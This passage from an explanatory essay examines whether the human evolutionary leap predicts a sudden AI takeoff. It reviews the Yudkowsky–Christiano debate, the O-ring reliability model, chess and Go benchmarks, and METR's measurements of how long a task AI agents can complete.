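| 50 | 8% | 61% | 8 times |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 62 times |

The same arithmetic applies to an AI model that has to get many steps right in a row. Whether the gain in ability is small again depends on how it is measured. Raising the success rate from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the number of successful tasks by about 4 per cent, but it also means removing four-fifths of all mistakes, which may be very hard.

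A large gain also requires everyone on the team to become more reliable. If one person in a team of ten improves their reliability from 0.95 to 0.99 and the other nine stay as they were, the team's success rate rises only from 60 to 62 per cent.

Reliable workers therefore benefit most from working with one another. For example, suppose two people with a *q* of 0.9 and two with a *q* of 0.5 work in pairs on products with two tasks. If the reliable people work together, the two pairs produce on average 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 good products. If each reliable person works with an unreliable one, the pairs produce 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Kremer used this to explain why workers with similar skills end up in the same companies, and why wages differ so much between countries.

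Mistakes often do less damage in practice than in the model. Someone who checks each task and catches 80 per cent of the mistakes raises a worker's effective reliability from 0.95 to 0.99, with no change in the worker's ability. Surgeons and pilots use checklists for this reason. The O-ring effect is strongest where nobody can detect or repair a mistake until the work is finished. A society that organises its work well therefore needs less ability to get the same result.

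### Beating rivals and adding to output

Some rewards depend entirely on being ahead of others. If every chess player became 100 rating points stronger, nobody's chance of winning would change. Only one household in twenty can be in the top 5 per cent by income, and universities have a limited number of tenured posts. High income and tenure are two of the outcomes on which the most precocious children did best. If every child had scored higher, the people who got tenure would have had higher scores, but there would not have been many more tenured posts.

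A new invention adds to what everyone can do, but if two people invent the same thing, only one gets the patent. Alexander Graham Bell's application for the telephone and Elisha Gray's notice of a similar device reached the US Patent Office on the same day in 1876. Bell became famous and rich, yet without him people would probably have had telephones at about the same time. Counting clever people's patents can therefore overstate how much they add to technology. It can also understate their contribution, because inventors usually collect only a small part of the benefits of their inventions.

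In 1990 John Hunter, Frank Schmidt and Michael Judiesch combined studies that had measured the amount or value of what individual workers produced. In simple jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produced about 19 per cent more than the average worker, and in the most complicated jobs about 48 per cent more. Estimates of the correlation between test scores and job performance range from about 0.3 to 0.5. Multiplying the 48 per cent by this correlation suggests that in complicated jobs, 15 extra IQ points (one standard deviation) are associated with 15 to 25 per cent more output. That gain is useful but far smaller than the difference between human and chimpanzee societies.

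This average leaves out the rare discovery that changes what everyone else can do. It also leaves out power over other people, which counts as worldly impact even when it adds nothing to output. A general who is slightly better than the enemy's may win a war and decide who governs a country. But such a small advantage can decide the outcome only if the two sides are otherwise closely matched.

### How wide is the human range?

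Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point on a scale of intelligence, so AI should pass from one to the other very quickly. Vinding tests this with chess. He gives Elo ratings of about 300 for an early beginner and 800 for a novice, and the highest recorded human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Vinding cites estimates that a perfect player would be rated around 3,600. The gap between an early beginner and Carlsen would then be more than three times the gap between Carlsen and a perfect player.

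The history of computer chess also suggests that human ability at the game spans a wide range. By Vinding's account, computers could beat a novice in the 1950s but did not beat the world champion until 1997, when they had about a million times as much computing power. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) checked these dates and arrived at a longer period of 49 years, from 1957 to 2006. In 1957 an early program seems to have played at a rating of about 800, though the source for that rating is poor. The paper uses 2006 rather than 1997 as the end date because Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov in one match did not prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 a program called Rybka reached 2,902, above Kasparov's best rating of 2,851 and the record Carlsen set later.

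Vinding's upper limit is less certain. AI Impacts knew of no upper bound on chess performance, and the best program on the Swedish list it used was rated 3,558 in July 2020. Programs have since exceeded 3,600 on other lists, although ratings from different lists are not strictly comparable. The distance above the best humans also probably looks smaller in chess than it would in other fields, because perfect play by both sides almost certainly leads to a draw. An excellent player can therefore draw with a perfect one fairly often and lose few rating points. Scientific research has no equivalent of a draw that limits how far ahead the better side can get.

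The human range in chess also mostly reflects differences in training. Carlsen learned the rules at about five, and within some twenty years he had gone from the bottom of that range to the top with the same brain. Yudkowsky's claim is about differences in brain design, so the gap between a beginner and a champion isn't direct evidence against it. A fairer test would compare people who had all practised seriously for years, and their ratings would be much closer together. But an AI developer who wants a machine to replace an expert has to match the expert's training as well as the brain, so the wide range is the relevant one for that purpose.

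Other tasks took less time. These are AI Impacts' estimates:

| Task | Part of the human range | Time for AI to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to better than any human | About 49 years |
| Go | Beginner to better than any human | More than 30 years |
| StarCraft | Beginner to top professional | About 20 years |
| Recognising objects in photographs | Untrained to trained person | 3 years |

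AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) reports that AI finished crossing that range in 2017. Korzekwa (2020) dates both the first StarCraft program and the first to play at beginner level to 1998, and counts DeepMind's AlphaStar as superhuman in 2018. AI Impacts (2020) more cautiously describes AlphaStar as playing at a high professional level. StarCraft is a fast war game, and researchers argued over whether AlphaStar won partly because it could give commands faster and more precisely than people.

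Slate Star Codex had earlier repeated the argument for a narrow range in an introduction to superintelligence, but found AI Impacts' evidence against it very convincing overall. The evidence refutes the claim that AI must pass through the human range in an instant. It is less useful for predicting how long a crossing will take, because that depends on the speed of progress as well as the distance. Chess took 49 years, most of them when computers were slow and few people worked on the problem. The photographs took three years partly because researchers had just learned how to train large neural networks. Three of the four tasks are games, where a program can play millions of practice matches and the winner is always clear.

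### What an impaired brain already contains

A well-designed machine can still perform badly if one part is broken, which weakens the argument that human abilities span a narrow range because human brains are similar. Katja Grace of AI Impacts applied this point in 2015 to building a machine from scratch. In her example, a rocket car barely moves because its fuel tank is broken. Repairing it might take an afternoon, because almost all the work of making a fast rocket car is already done. Someone whose first homemade car has just reached two miles per hour may have matched the broken rocket car's speed for now, but could need two centuries to build a working rocket car.

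A severely impaired human brain is like the broken rocket car, and a machine that performs equally badly is like the homemade one. They perform badly for different reasons, so the next improvement to each would be very different in size. Grace adds that the brain of someone who has just died closely resembles a living one. AI surpassed the performance of a dead person long ago, but nobody concluded from this that it would soon surpass living people.

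Second, she argues that evolution would produce a range of ability among people however hard intelligence is to design. Every generation acquires new harmful mutations, and natural selection gradually removes them. If, for example, each child had on average one new mutation that slightly impaired the brain, and selection removed 1 per cent of such mutations per generation, the average number per person would settle at 100, where selection removes mutations as fast as they arrive. By chance, about one person in forty would have more than 120, and about one in forty would have fewer than 80. People with fewer mutations would tend to be cleverer, but their brains would not have a better design. This spread would exist however much engineering the next real improvement to the design needed.

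Grace suggests that mutations plausibly cause much of the variation, but says the inference would be stronger if the harm from a typical mutation were closely related to the difficulty of a typical improvement. Later genetic studies partly support her explanation. Rare mutations that disable a gene tend to lower ability, but much of the ordinary genetic variation comes from thousands of common variants with tiny effects, many of which are not obviously faults. Family and schooling also account for some of the differences, and they don't change the basic design either.

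Her argument doesn't imply that AI will improve slowly once it reaches the level of a weak human. A machine can have faults of its own, and its developers may suddenly get much better results by fixing one. How quickly that happens depends on the machine's faults, and we can't learn about those by comparing an ordinary person with Einstein.

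## Does the human case tell us how AI development will go?

Natural selection produced human intelligence without aiming at it, while AI developers choose what to build. The human leap is a good guide to AI only if that difference doesn't matter much. Most of this debate is about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes human evolution as the usual evidence for expecting discontinuous progress.

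### Three claims about a sudden takeoff

People who expect a sudden takeoff may mean any of these things:

| Claim | What happens to ability | What happens to impact |
|---|---|---|
| Ability jumps | It rises far above its past trend in one step | It probably jumps too |
| Only impact jumps | It rises smoothly | It leaps when ability passes a threshold |
| Growth is smooth but fast | It rises smoothly at an increasing rate | It keeps pace with ability |

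AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. By that measure, computer chess jumped by a little over five years in 2007. Fermi's reactor was a jump in impact alone, because a slight increase in *k* turned a reaction that died out into one that kept growing.

Smooth growth can also feel sudden to people living through it. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* calls progress discontinuous only if growth switches to a new pattern, whereas a takeoff can be fast under a single pattern that keeps getting steeper. Christiano sketched such a pattern in a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, in which AI makes AI research twice as fast, then twice as fast again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would happen within a year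 of the first, with no break in the curve.

Christiano expects a "slow takeoff", but the name is misleading because growth would still be much faster than it is today. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano 2018) defines a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of 19 per cent a year, compared with about 3 per cent today. Christiano has since put the chance of a takeoff that does not meet this definition at about 30 per cent.

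The human case is poor evidence for a jump in ability, because brains grew over tens of thousands of generations and nobody knows how ability changed along the way. It is better evidence that impact can jump while ability rises smoothly, but whether human impact did jump depends on the timescale. The 12,000 years since farming began are 0.2 per cent of the time since the split from chimpanzees, so on an evolutionary timescale the rise in impact looks almost vertical. On the scale of human lives, it was mostly slow. Energy use rose 20,000-fold in those 12,000 years, an average of one doubling every 840 years, with most of the growth in the last few centuries. That looks more like smooth growth that sped up. Applying this to AI requires deciding whether a year of AI research corresponds to a few human generations or to thousands.

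### What was evolution selecting for?

Christiano doesn't think the human leap tells us much about AI. Chimpanzees' survival hardly depended on technology, science or accumulated knowledge, so he would not be surprised if some simple changes made them much better at all three. The traits that selection favors can also shift quickly when a species or its surroundings change. Once hominins began to benefit from culture, abilities that had barely mattered before could improve rapidly.

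In a hypothetical example, selection improves whatever trait it favours by 1 per cent per generation. It favours climbing for 900 generations, then learning from others for 100. Someone who measured only learning would see no progress for 900 generations and then a 2.7-fold rise, even though reproductive success could have improved steadily throughout. A breeder who selected for learning from the start would have had the same rise by the hundredth generation.

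Like the breeder, AI developers look for improvements in usefulness at every stage, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise fairly smoothly. In an interview, he said that reasoning should appear much earlier in AI if developers optimize for it. The machine that corresponds to a chimpanzee would then be much more useful than a chimpanzee.

He also points out that evolution has no foresight. Human intelligence has been extremely good for groups of humans, but selection acts mostly on individuals, who gain little from passing their knowledge to the next generation. So evolution produced a species that dominates the world without selecting for that outcome.

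Carl Shulman, who wrote about evolution and AI with Bostrom, gives a related reason why selection for intelligence might be weak in other animals. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress* (2021), he cites claims that IQ correlates with job performance at 0.6 or more for scientists and doctors but only about 0.2 for simple manual work. Elephants and killer whales have no hands to carry out clever ideas, so he supposes that extra intelligence might bring them four to ten times less benefit. The figures for animals are guesses, but the reasoning is plausible, and it means a species can have a large brain for millions of years without much pressure to become cleverer.

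### Why AI Impacts finds the argument weak

AI Impacts calls the human case the argument from "hominid variation" and accepts that evolution seems to have produced a jump in the returns to intelligence, if not in intelligence itself. Its main objection, like Christiano's, is that evolution was optimizing for short-term physical and social success, and it isn't clear that early humans were far ahead of other hominins by that standard. Someone selecting for human-like achievements instead could probably have produced a somewhat less capable version of a human with a chimpanzee-sized brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which made sophisticated tools with a brain not much larger than that, makes this easier to believe.

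A related argument is that larger brains gave humans their advantage, so AI should improve disproportionately when developers add hardware. AI Impacts replies that if adding hardware were a cheap way to get large gains, developers would already be using a great deal of it by the time they approached human-level AI. They could get a sudden gain this way only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for instance because someone had just found a much better algorithm.

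The group names three questions whose answers could change its mind: whether individual humans are radically better than apes on particular measures, how much of human success comes from individual ability, and how brain size relates to intelligence. So far, individual humans appear to differ enormously from apes in copying and language but much less in memory and physical reasoning, and the effects of individual ability can't be separated cleanly from those of culture. Shulman puts the correlation between brain size and cognitive test results among living people at 0.3 to 0.4, so brain size accounts for roughly a tenth to a sixth of the variation. That shows size matters somewhat within our species, but the threefold increase from apes to humans is far outside the range these studies cover.

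AI Impacts also starts from the view that large jumps are rare in any technology. It has verified only about five cases in which one advance was worth more than ten years of earlier progress, though it knows of several other likely ones. It leaves out measures that start at zero, such as the number of scooters of a new model on its first day of production. This exclusion matters here because humans may have been the first species to have open-ended cumulative culture. The group argues that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure that people could already track. For early human culture, population and territory are reasonable broader measures, and our population stayed small for most of the last 300,000 years.

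### Would simple changes have given other animals culture?

Richard Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, turns Christiano's argument into two questions. Are there simple changes that would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture? And will people building AI continually pursue every change that is both simple and powerful? Ngo is 50 per cent confident that the answer to the first is yes, and 30 per cent confident that the answer to the second is yes. If Christiano's argument needed both answers to be yes, and the answers were independent, it would have a 15 per cent chance of working, though Ngo doesn't multiply the figures himself. He also says that it is very hard to give either question a precise meaning.

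On the first question, he weighs three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

| Main reason other animals lack these skills | Ngo's credence | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The skills are of little use without better general and social abilities | 40% | A skill could become valuable quite suddenly |
| The skills would be useful, but selection does not directly favour them | 45% | Developers can avoid the problem by selecting for usefulness |
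| The skills are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | New skills could come quickly once others are in place |

The models of cultural transmission support the idea that culture suddenly becomes useful. Anything that reduces copying errors, such as a better memory, could bring a species to the point where this happens. Ngo adds that larger social groups could have the same effect.

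Christiano's own explanation is that natural selection hadn't favored the skills culture requires. The first individual with a talent for language gains nothing from it, because there are no listeners. Listeners also need some assurance that speakers aren't deceiving them, and speakers need some reason to share what they know. But animals have overcome similar obstacles to helping one another, often by helping relatives first. Ngo finds it hard to see why proto-culture didn't spread in the same way if it would have been even more useful than ordinary helping. He still considers Christiano's explanation the most likely, because he finds it plausible that a few thousand years of strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

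Complexity is harder to judge. Human infants learn language easily. If that ability rests on many earlier improvements in general cognition, chimpanzees couldn't have acquired it through a simple change. Grammar might instead reflect patterns of thought our ancestors already had.

These explanations overlap more than the separate percentages suggest. Henrich's start-up problem, for example, belongs to the first two at once.

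### Will developers overlook something simple?

AI researchers might miss something important, as evolution may have. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert described the limits of simple neural networks in *Perceptrons* (1969), much of the field dismissed the approach that now dominates it. Ngo doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. Researchers can learn from the human example, but they still don't understand very well how human intelligence works.

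A reply to his essay, *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make*, objects that his second question tells us little about takeoff. It argues that the important difference between evolution and people is what they select for, not how well they do it. Evolution favoured short-term fitness, which culture did little to improve, while people favour usefulness, which culture does improve. On this view, developers could overlook many good ideas and still make steadier progress than evolution did. The reply is right that Ngo's wording is too strong, since Christiano's argument doesn't require developers to find *every* simple improvement, but it does require that they not miss a very large one for long.

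The way people build modern AI makes this harder to guarantee. Engineers choose a neural network's general structure and the training task, and an automatic process then sets its parameters. Ngo draws three consequences:

- New ideas may interact with growing computing power. Suppose a program's ability is 10 with today's computers and will be 1,000 with tomorrow's. An idea that adds 10 doubles ability if someone finds it today but makes almost no difference tomorrow. An idea that doubles ability is worth 10 points today and 1,000 tomorrow, so a late discovery causes a bigger jump. Ngo thinks AI has probably been moving towards ideas of the second sort.
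- Researchers can't easily see what the parameters do, which makes it easier to miss an important improvement.
- Developers may not be able to train directly for what they want. They may train on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 to predict text.

The last of these is a serious problem for Christiano, because the usefulness of a text predictor is then partly a by-product, as human science was a by-product of selection for survival. He answers that abrupt changes can happen within a single training process without happening across the whole field. Developers compare the finished models, drop those that are not useful and spend more on the rest. People can also make up for a model's weaknesses while it does what it is good at, so a half-finished AI can be valuable in a way that a half-finished human never was, since an animal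 in the wild has to do everything for itself.

Christiano also expects smaller jumps on problems that already attract more people and money. Yudkowsky tested this in 2021 with EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from very little practice. By one estimate, the best earlier system of the same kind would have needed about four times as much practice to match it. Christiano was not very surprised, because few people had been working on that problem. He said he would be surprised if a result from an area with so few researchers turned out to be crucial for something valuable, such as robotics.

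His prediction depends on how broadly one defines a field. When the Wright brothers flew in 1903, many people had worked on balloons and airships but far fewer on powered aeroplanes. One could have used the rule to predict a smooth advance by taking the field to be flight, or a jump by taking it to be powered aeroplanes. Anyone using the rule to forecast AI has to say beforehand which field the decisive advance will belong to.

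### What a small change to an ape brain made possible

Yudkowsky replied to *Takeoff speeds* in the same 2021 debate. He accepted that developers who select for general ability should get a somewhat different curve from the one evolution produced. But he argued that the human case still holds a lesson, because a change that evolution found by accident still exists for others to find.

He argues that natural selection can add only so many genes in a few million years, so the change from an ape brain to a human one was fairly small. Yet it gave people the capacity for a huge range of new tasks. They can do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy, which nobody's ancestors did to survive, with brains that evolved for making handaxes and outwitting one another. He concludes that a small improvement to some designs brings many abilities at once, and that AI developers might come across such a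 design.

He also attacks the assumption that having most of the ingredients should produce much of the impact. Chimpanzees have perhaps 95 per cent of the ingredients of a human brain, but nothing like 10 per cent of human impact. No digital currency with 95 per cent of Bitcoin's ideas was handling a tenth as many transactions a year earlier. In his view, Christiano treats smooth progress as the default and then looks for reasons to dismiss every exception.

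This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks such a leap is impossible, but it doesn't establish how often one happens. Christiano predicts that jumps are rare where a lot of money is at stake, and little was at stake when Bitcoin began as a tiny project. The comparison with chimpanzees also leaves out the species in between. *Homo erectus* used fire and stone tools and spread from Africa as far as Java. If it were still alive, it might be an example of a primate with a modest fraction of human impact.

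It is also somewhat unclear which change Yudkowsky has in mind. In *Shulman and Yudkowsky on AI progress*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra clarifies that he thinks the important innovation came somewhere between the dinosaurs and the birds or primates, and let brains in those groups scale up better. He doesn't claim a giant improvement in the brain's algorithm between chimpanzees and humans, which would have come much later. Shulman's evidence suggests that the earlier innovation was in the brain's "hardware". Across rodent species, brain mass grows roughly as *n*^1.6, where *n* is the number of neurons, but across primates it grows only as about *n*^1.1. A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons is therefore about 40 times as heavy, while a primate brain is only about 13 times as heavy.

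Cotra then asks why the matching innovation in AI should lie in the future. It could be the neural network itself, or backpropagation, the training method that became popular in the 1980s. If so, AI already has its equivalent of the primate brain and only needs to scale it up. The human case would then be an argument for large gains from scaling, which developers can watch as they happen, and a weaker argument for a sudden new insight.

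### AI starts with the culture that early humans lacked

If human power comes largely from accumulated culture, we have a further reason to doubt that AI will repeat the human leap. Our ancestors had to build up a culture while they were still evolving the ability to learn from it. Language models have had a vast supply of human writing from the start, so training has always rewarded them for learning from it. That supply will also stay fairly constant until AI systems add a lot to human knowledge themselves. On this argument, models should get steadily better at using existing human knowledge, without a sudden jump when that knowledge first becomes available.

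The argument removes one reason to expect a jump but could add another. Early humans crossed the threshold for culture hundreds of thousands of years before anyone invented physics, whereas an AI that crossed a threshold in its ability to *use* knowledge would find physics already written down. Steady improvement so far is evidence against such a threshold in the range that models have already covered, but much weaker evidence against one beyond it. A source of training data other than text, such as the results of a model's own experiments, might also speed up AI progress much as farming sped up human progress.

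Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), makes a related argument against a more specific prediction. The "sharp left turn" is the idea that training will create something inside an AI that learns much faster than the training process itself, just as evolution created human minds that then outpaced evolution. Pope thinks the human leap came from an unusual weakness in how evolution works. An animal's brain learns constantly, but almost everything it learns is lost when it dies, and only its genes pass to the next generation. If a brain learns something every second, it takes nearly 800 million steps in a 25-year generation, while evolution takes one. Culture let humans pass on a little of what they had learned, and progress became dramatically faster.

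Pope argues that AI training doesn't have this weakness, because it changes the model's parameters directly and developers keep the result. A breakthrough therefore couldn't cause a sudden jump by preserving a huge amount of learning that was previously wasted. Pope allows that AI could still improve very fast in other ways, such as by contributing to AI research or seeking out useful training data for itself.

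Critics reply that Pope explains away one feedback loop without ruling out others. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI and responded to Pope in 2023, thinks that sufficiently capable systems could find new ways to build on their own abilities, whatever the exact mechanism was in humans. Most deployed AI agents also have a version of the weakness Pope describes, because they lose much of what they learn during a task. The loss is less severe than in evolution, because developers can keep complete records and train the next model on them. But an AI that learned permanently from all its work could still improve much faster than today's agents.

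### Thresholds that AI might still cross

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to the human case in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They answer "Probably" to the question *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* They note that the length of the tasks AI models can complete has been rising along a fairly smooth exponential curve, but they don't find this reassuring, because a smooth increase in a cause can still produce a sharp change in its effect. Their example is the human brain, which grew gradually and has no engineering module that chimpanzee brains lack.

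The human case best supports the claim that impact can jump while its causes rise smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares concede to the cultural argument that language and science may have been thresholds for humans but not for AI, since AI models had some knowledge of both from the beginning. They suggest that AI might instead need long-term memory and continual learning, or might need several abilities to all be good enough before they work well together. Another possible threshold is the point at which AI can build better AI.

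They admit that nobody knows where these thresholds are, and comparing brain sizes doesn't help to find them. By their figures, GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-4, by an unofficial estimate, had about 1.8 trillion, a 1,200-fold increase in four years, or more than six triplings. The models became far more useful, but no single tripling changed the world as much as the tripling of the human brain eventually did. Parameters aren't neurons, so this doesn't refute the comparison. But it does show that tripling a system's size has no fixed effect, and that predicting the effect would require knowing what else was in place.

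Their book's main argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. They think AI that keeps getting better at predicting and steering the world will eventually surpass people. In their view, thresholds only make it more urgent to act early. Ngo thinks that Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect something much faster than most people do. He would rather researchers compare both of them with Hanson, who thinks AI will merely move the economy onto a steeper exponential curve.

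The strongest recent case for a jump in ability comes from Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies how AI might imitate the brain's learning methods. In 2025 he argued that language models won't lead to superhuman intelligence and that a different, more brain-like approach will. He expects that once this approach produces anything impressive, it will need very little further research to surpass people at almost everything, perhaps no more than 30 person-years. His evidence from humans is that they built science and industry with no outside teacher to imitate, using a learning method that hardly changed in the process. Most of the knowledge in language models, however, came from people.

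Judging by his earlier arguments, Christiano would probably object that new technologies usually start out worse than the ones they replace, and that where the stakes are high, investors notice them well before they take the lead. A brain-like AI would then have a period when it was promising but inferior, and many companies would be working to improve it. Byrnes's argument requires that period to be extremely short.

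The human case only partly supports him. It proves that a learning method capable of producing science exists and can run in something the size of a human brain. But mammals have had a cortex with much the same basic structure for perhaps 200 million years, and for nearly all that time it produced nothing like science. If earlier mammals mainly lacked brain size, developers with the right method could make up the difference quickly by adding computers. If they lacked language, hands or anyone to learn from, a brain-like AI might get those from people just as quickly. But if the method itself needed many small improvements between the first mammals and humans, developers might have to find those one at a time.

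## Do small gains in an AI model's accuracy let it complete much harder tasks?

AI researchers can measure both a gain in ability and its effects, which nobody can do for early hominins. The simplest measure of ability is accuracy, the share of single steps a model gets right. A small gain in accuracy could have a large effect on long tasks because each step is another chance to fail.

### Half the mistakes, twice the length

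Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes a task of *n* steps with probability *p*^*n*, as in Kremer's O-ring model. Setting this equal to one half gives the longest task that the model finishes half the time:

*n* = ln(0.5) / ln(*p*).

Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 gives the longest task it finishes four times out of five.

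| Accuracy per step | Mistakes per 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 7 | 2 |
| 95% | 50 | 14 | 4 |
| 99% | 10 | 69 | 22 |
| 99.5% | 5 | 138 | 45 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 693 | 223 |

If a model gets each step of a task right 99 per cent of the time, raising that accuracy by half a percentage point adds 69 steps to the length of task it has a 50 per cent chance of completing. The same gain adds less than half a step if the model starts at 90 per cent.

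The formula contains no threshold, however. When mistakes are rare, it is close to 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so a model that makes mistakes half as often can finish a task twice as long. The effect looks large when accuracy is measured in percentage points because a rise of half a point, from 99% to 99.5%, halves the rate of mistakes.

The same arithmetic can make progress look slower than it is to someone who watches only single-step accuracy. For the longest task a model can complete to double from one step to two, then four, eight and sixteen, its accuracy on each step has to rise from 50 per cent to 71, 84, 92 and 96. Each rise is smaller than the last, even though the task length doubles each time. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this argument to explain how further spending on AI could pay off even while scores on short tests level out.

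### Adding up numbers from a list

Sinha's team also tested how well real models fit the formula. They gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, so a model could fail only by carrying out a step wrongly.

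The researchers first tested seven models from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the smallest in each family were nearly perfect on the first step, but the larger models went much longer without a mistake than the small ones. By turn 15, even the best model had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would not have reached that point until turn 69.

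The models fell short of the formula partly because mistakes led to more mistakes. The researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when all the earlier answers were right, but they also got worse when some were wrong. This is probably because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more of them.

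"Thinking" models, which developers train to reason in writing before they answer, did not have this problem. The Qwen3 versions stayed equally accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues then asked leading models to add up many numbers in a single turn, and found the longest sum that each got right at least 80 per cent of the time. This was 2,176 numbers for GPT-5, 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If mistakes were independent, these results would imply an accuracy per step of 99.99 per cent for GPT-5 and 99.81 per cent for Gemini. The two models would then differ by less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step, although GPT-5's longest sum was 18 times as long as Gemini's.

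That is a clear case of a small gain with a large effect, but the task is artificial, and a pocket calculator does it perfectly. Agents that choose their own steps may do worse. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) finds that the risk of failure accelerates as a task goes on, and that the performance of self-directed agents can collapse within sixteen steps.

Self-correction lets a model complete longer tasks. If a model gets 99 per cent of steps right, and notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, only one step in 1,000 stays wrong. The longest task it can complete about half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693.

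### Measuring tasks in human time

The steps in real work are unequal, so METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, measures the length of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, and had AI models attempt them. For each model, they fitted a curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. It does not measure how long the model itself works.

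The best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50 per cent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of 15 minutes. Both kinds of horizon had been doubling about every seven months. The researchers also read transcripts of failed runs and noticed that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked.

Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the curves. Perhaps an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time, just as a radioactive atom has a constant chance of decaying. Its 50 per cent horizon would then be its half-life. An agent with a half-life of one day has a 50 per cent chance of getting through Monday's work but only a 25 per cent chance of getting through Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains why it can't do a two-day task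 by doing a one-day task twice. For any success rate *q*, the horizon would be

ln(*q*) / ln(0.5)

times the half-life. That is about a third of it for 80 per cent success, a seventh for 90 per cent and a seventieth for 99 per cent. On this model, horizons that double every seven months require the failure rate per minute to halve every seven months, which is hardly a small gain.

People's success rates fell more slowly as tasks got longer than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate predicts a 6 per cent success rate at 12 hours, but their actual rate was still above 20 per cent. Ord suggested that people may be better at recovering from earlier mistakes, and pointed out that pooling results from people of different ability would produce the same slower decline.

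### Does the risk of failure change along the way?

Ord soon changed his mind about AI agents too. Gus Hamilton (2026) had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

e^(−(*t*/*s*)^*κ*).

Here *s* sets the time scale, and *κ* describes how the failure rate changes. The rate is constant if *κ* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *κ* is below 1. Estimates of *κ* were between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted that his assumption of a constant failure rate was probably wrong.

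The choice of curve matters most to anyone who needs reliable results. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of up to ten minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of up to 37 seconds if *κ* were 0.6. METR's original study did not have enough data to measure horizons at success rates as high as 95 per cent, so we cannot tell from it which figure is more accurate.

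An agent's failure rate across many tasks can fall over time even if its failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose that half of all tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. Across all tasks, the agent fails 28 per cent of the time in the first hour. Of the runs that last ten hours, only 7 per cent fail in the next hour, because nearly all the remaining runs are on the easier tasks.

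Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's can't separate these explanations, but that repeated runs of the same task can help. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding at it four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a similar task four times as long. The length at which four runs all succeed half the time should therefore be four times shorter than the ordinary horizon. In an analysis of METR's data that Zhao cites, it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter. Either the risk of failure rises as an agent gets further into a task, or human time is a loose measure of how difficult a task is for AI. Determining which would require tests of the same task at several lengths, and METR's data contain none.

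Hamilton has a related concern, that a two-day task probably differs in kind from a two-hour one. Compounding makes a model better at *longer* tasks, which are not always harder. Suppose a task has 99 easy steps, each of which a model gets right 99.9 per cent of the time, and one hard step, which it gets right 5 per cent of the time. The model completes the task 4.5 per cent of the time. Cutting its mistakes on the easy steps by nine-tenths raises this only to about 5 per cent, but raising its success on the hard step to 50 per cent raises it to 45 per cent. If most long tasks contain a step like that, completing longer tasks depends on new abilities as well as fewer mistakes.

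### The longest horizons are the least certain

Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimates for several leading models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached at least 16 hours. Globaia, which charts METR's data, estimates that the frontier was roughly 17 hours in April 2026 and had doubled every 129 days since 2023. But METR warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

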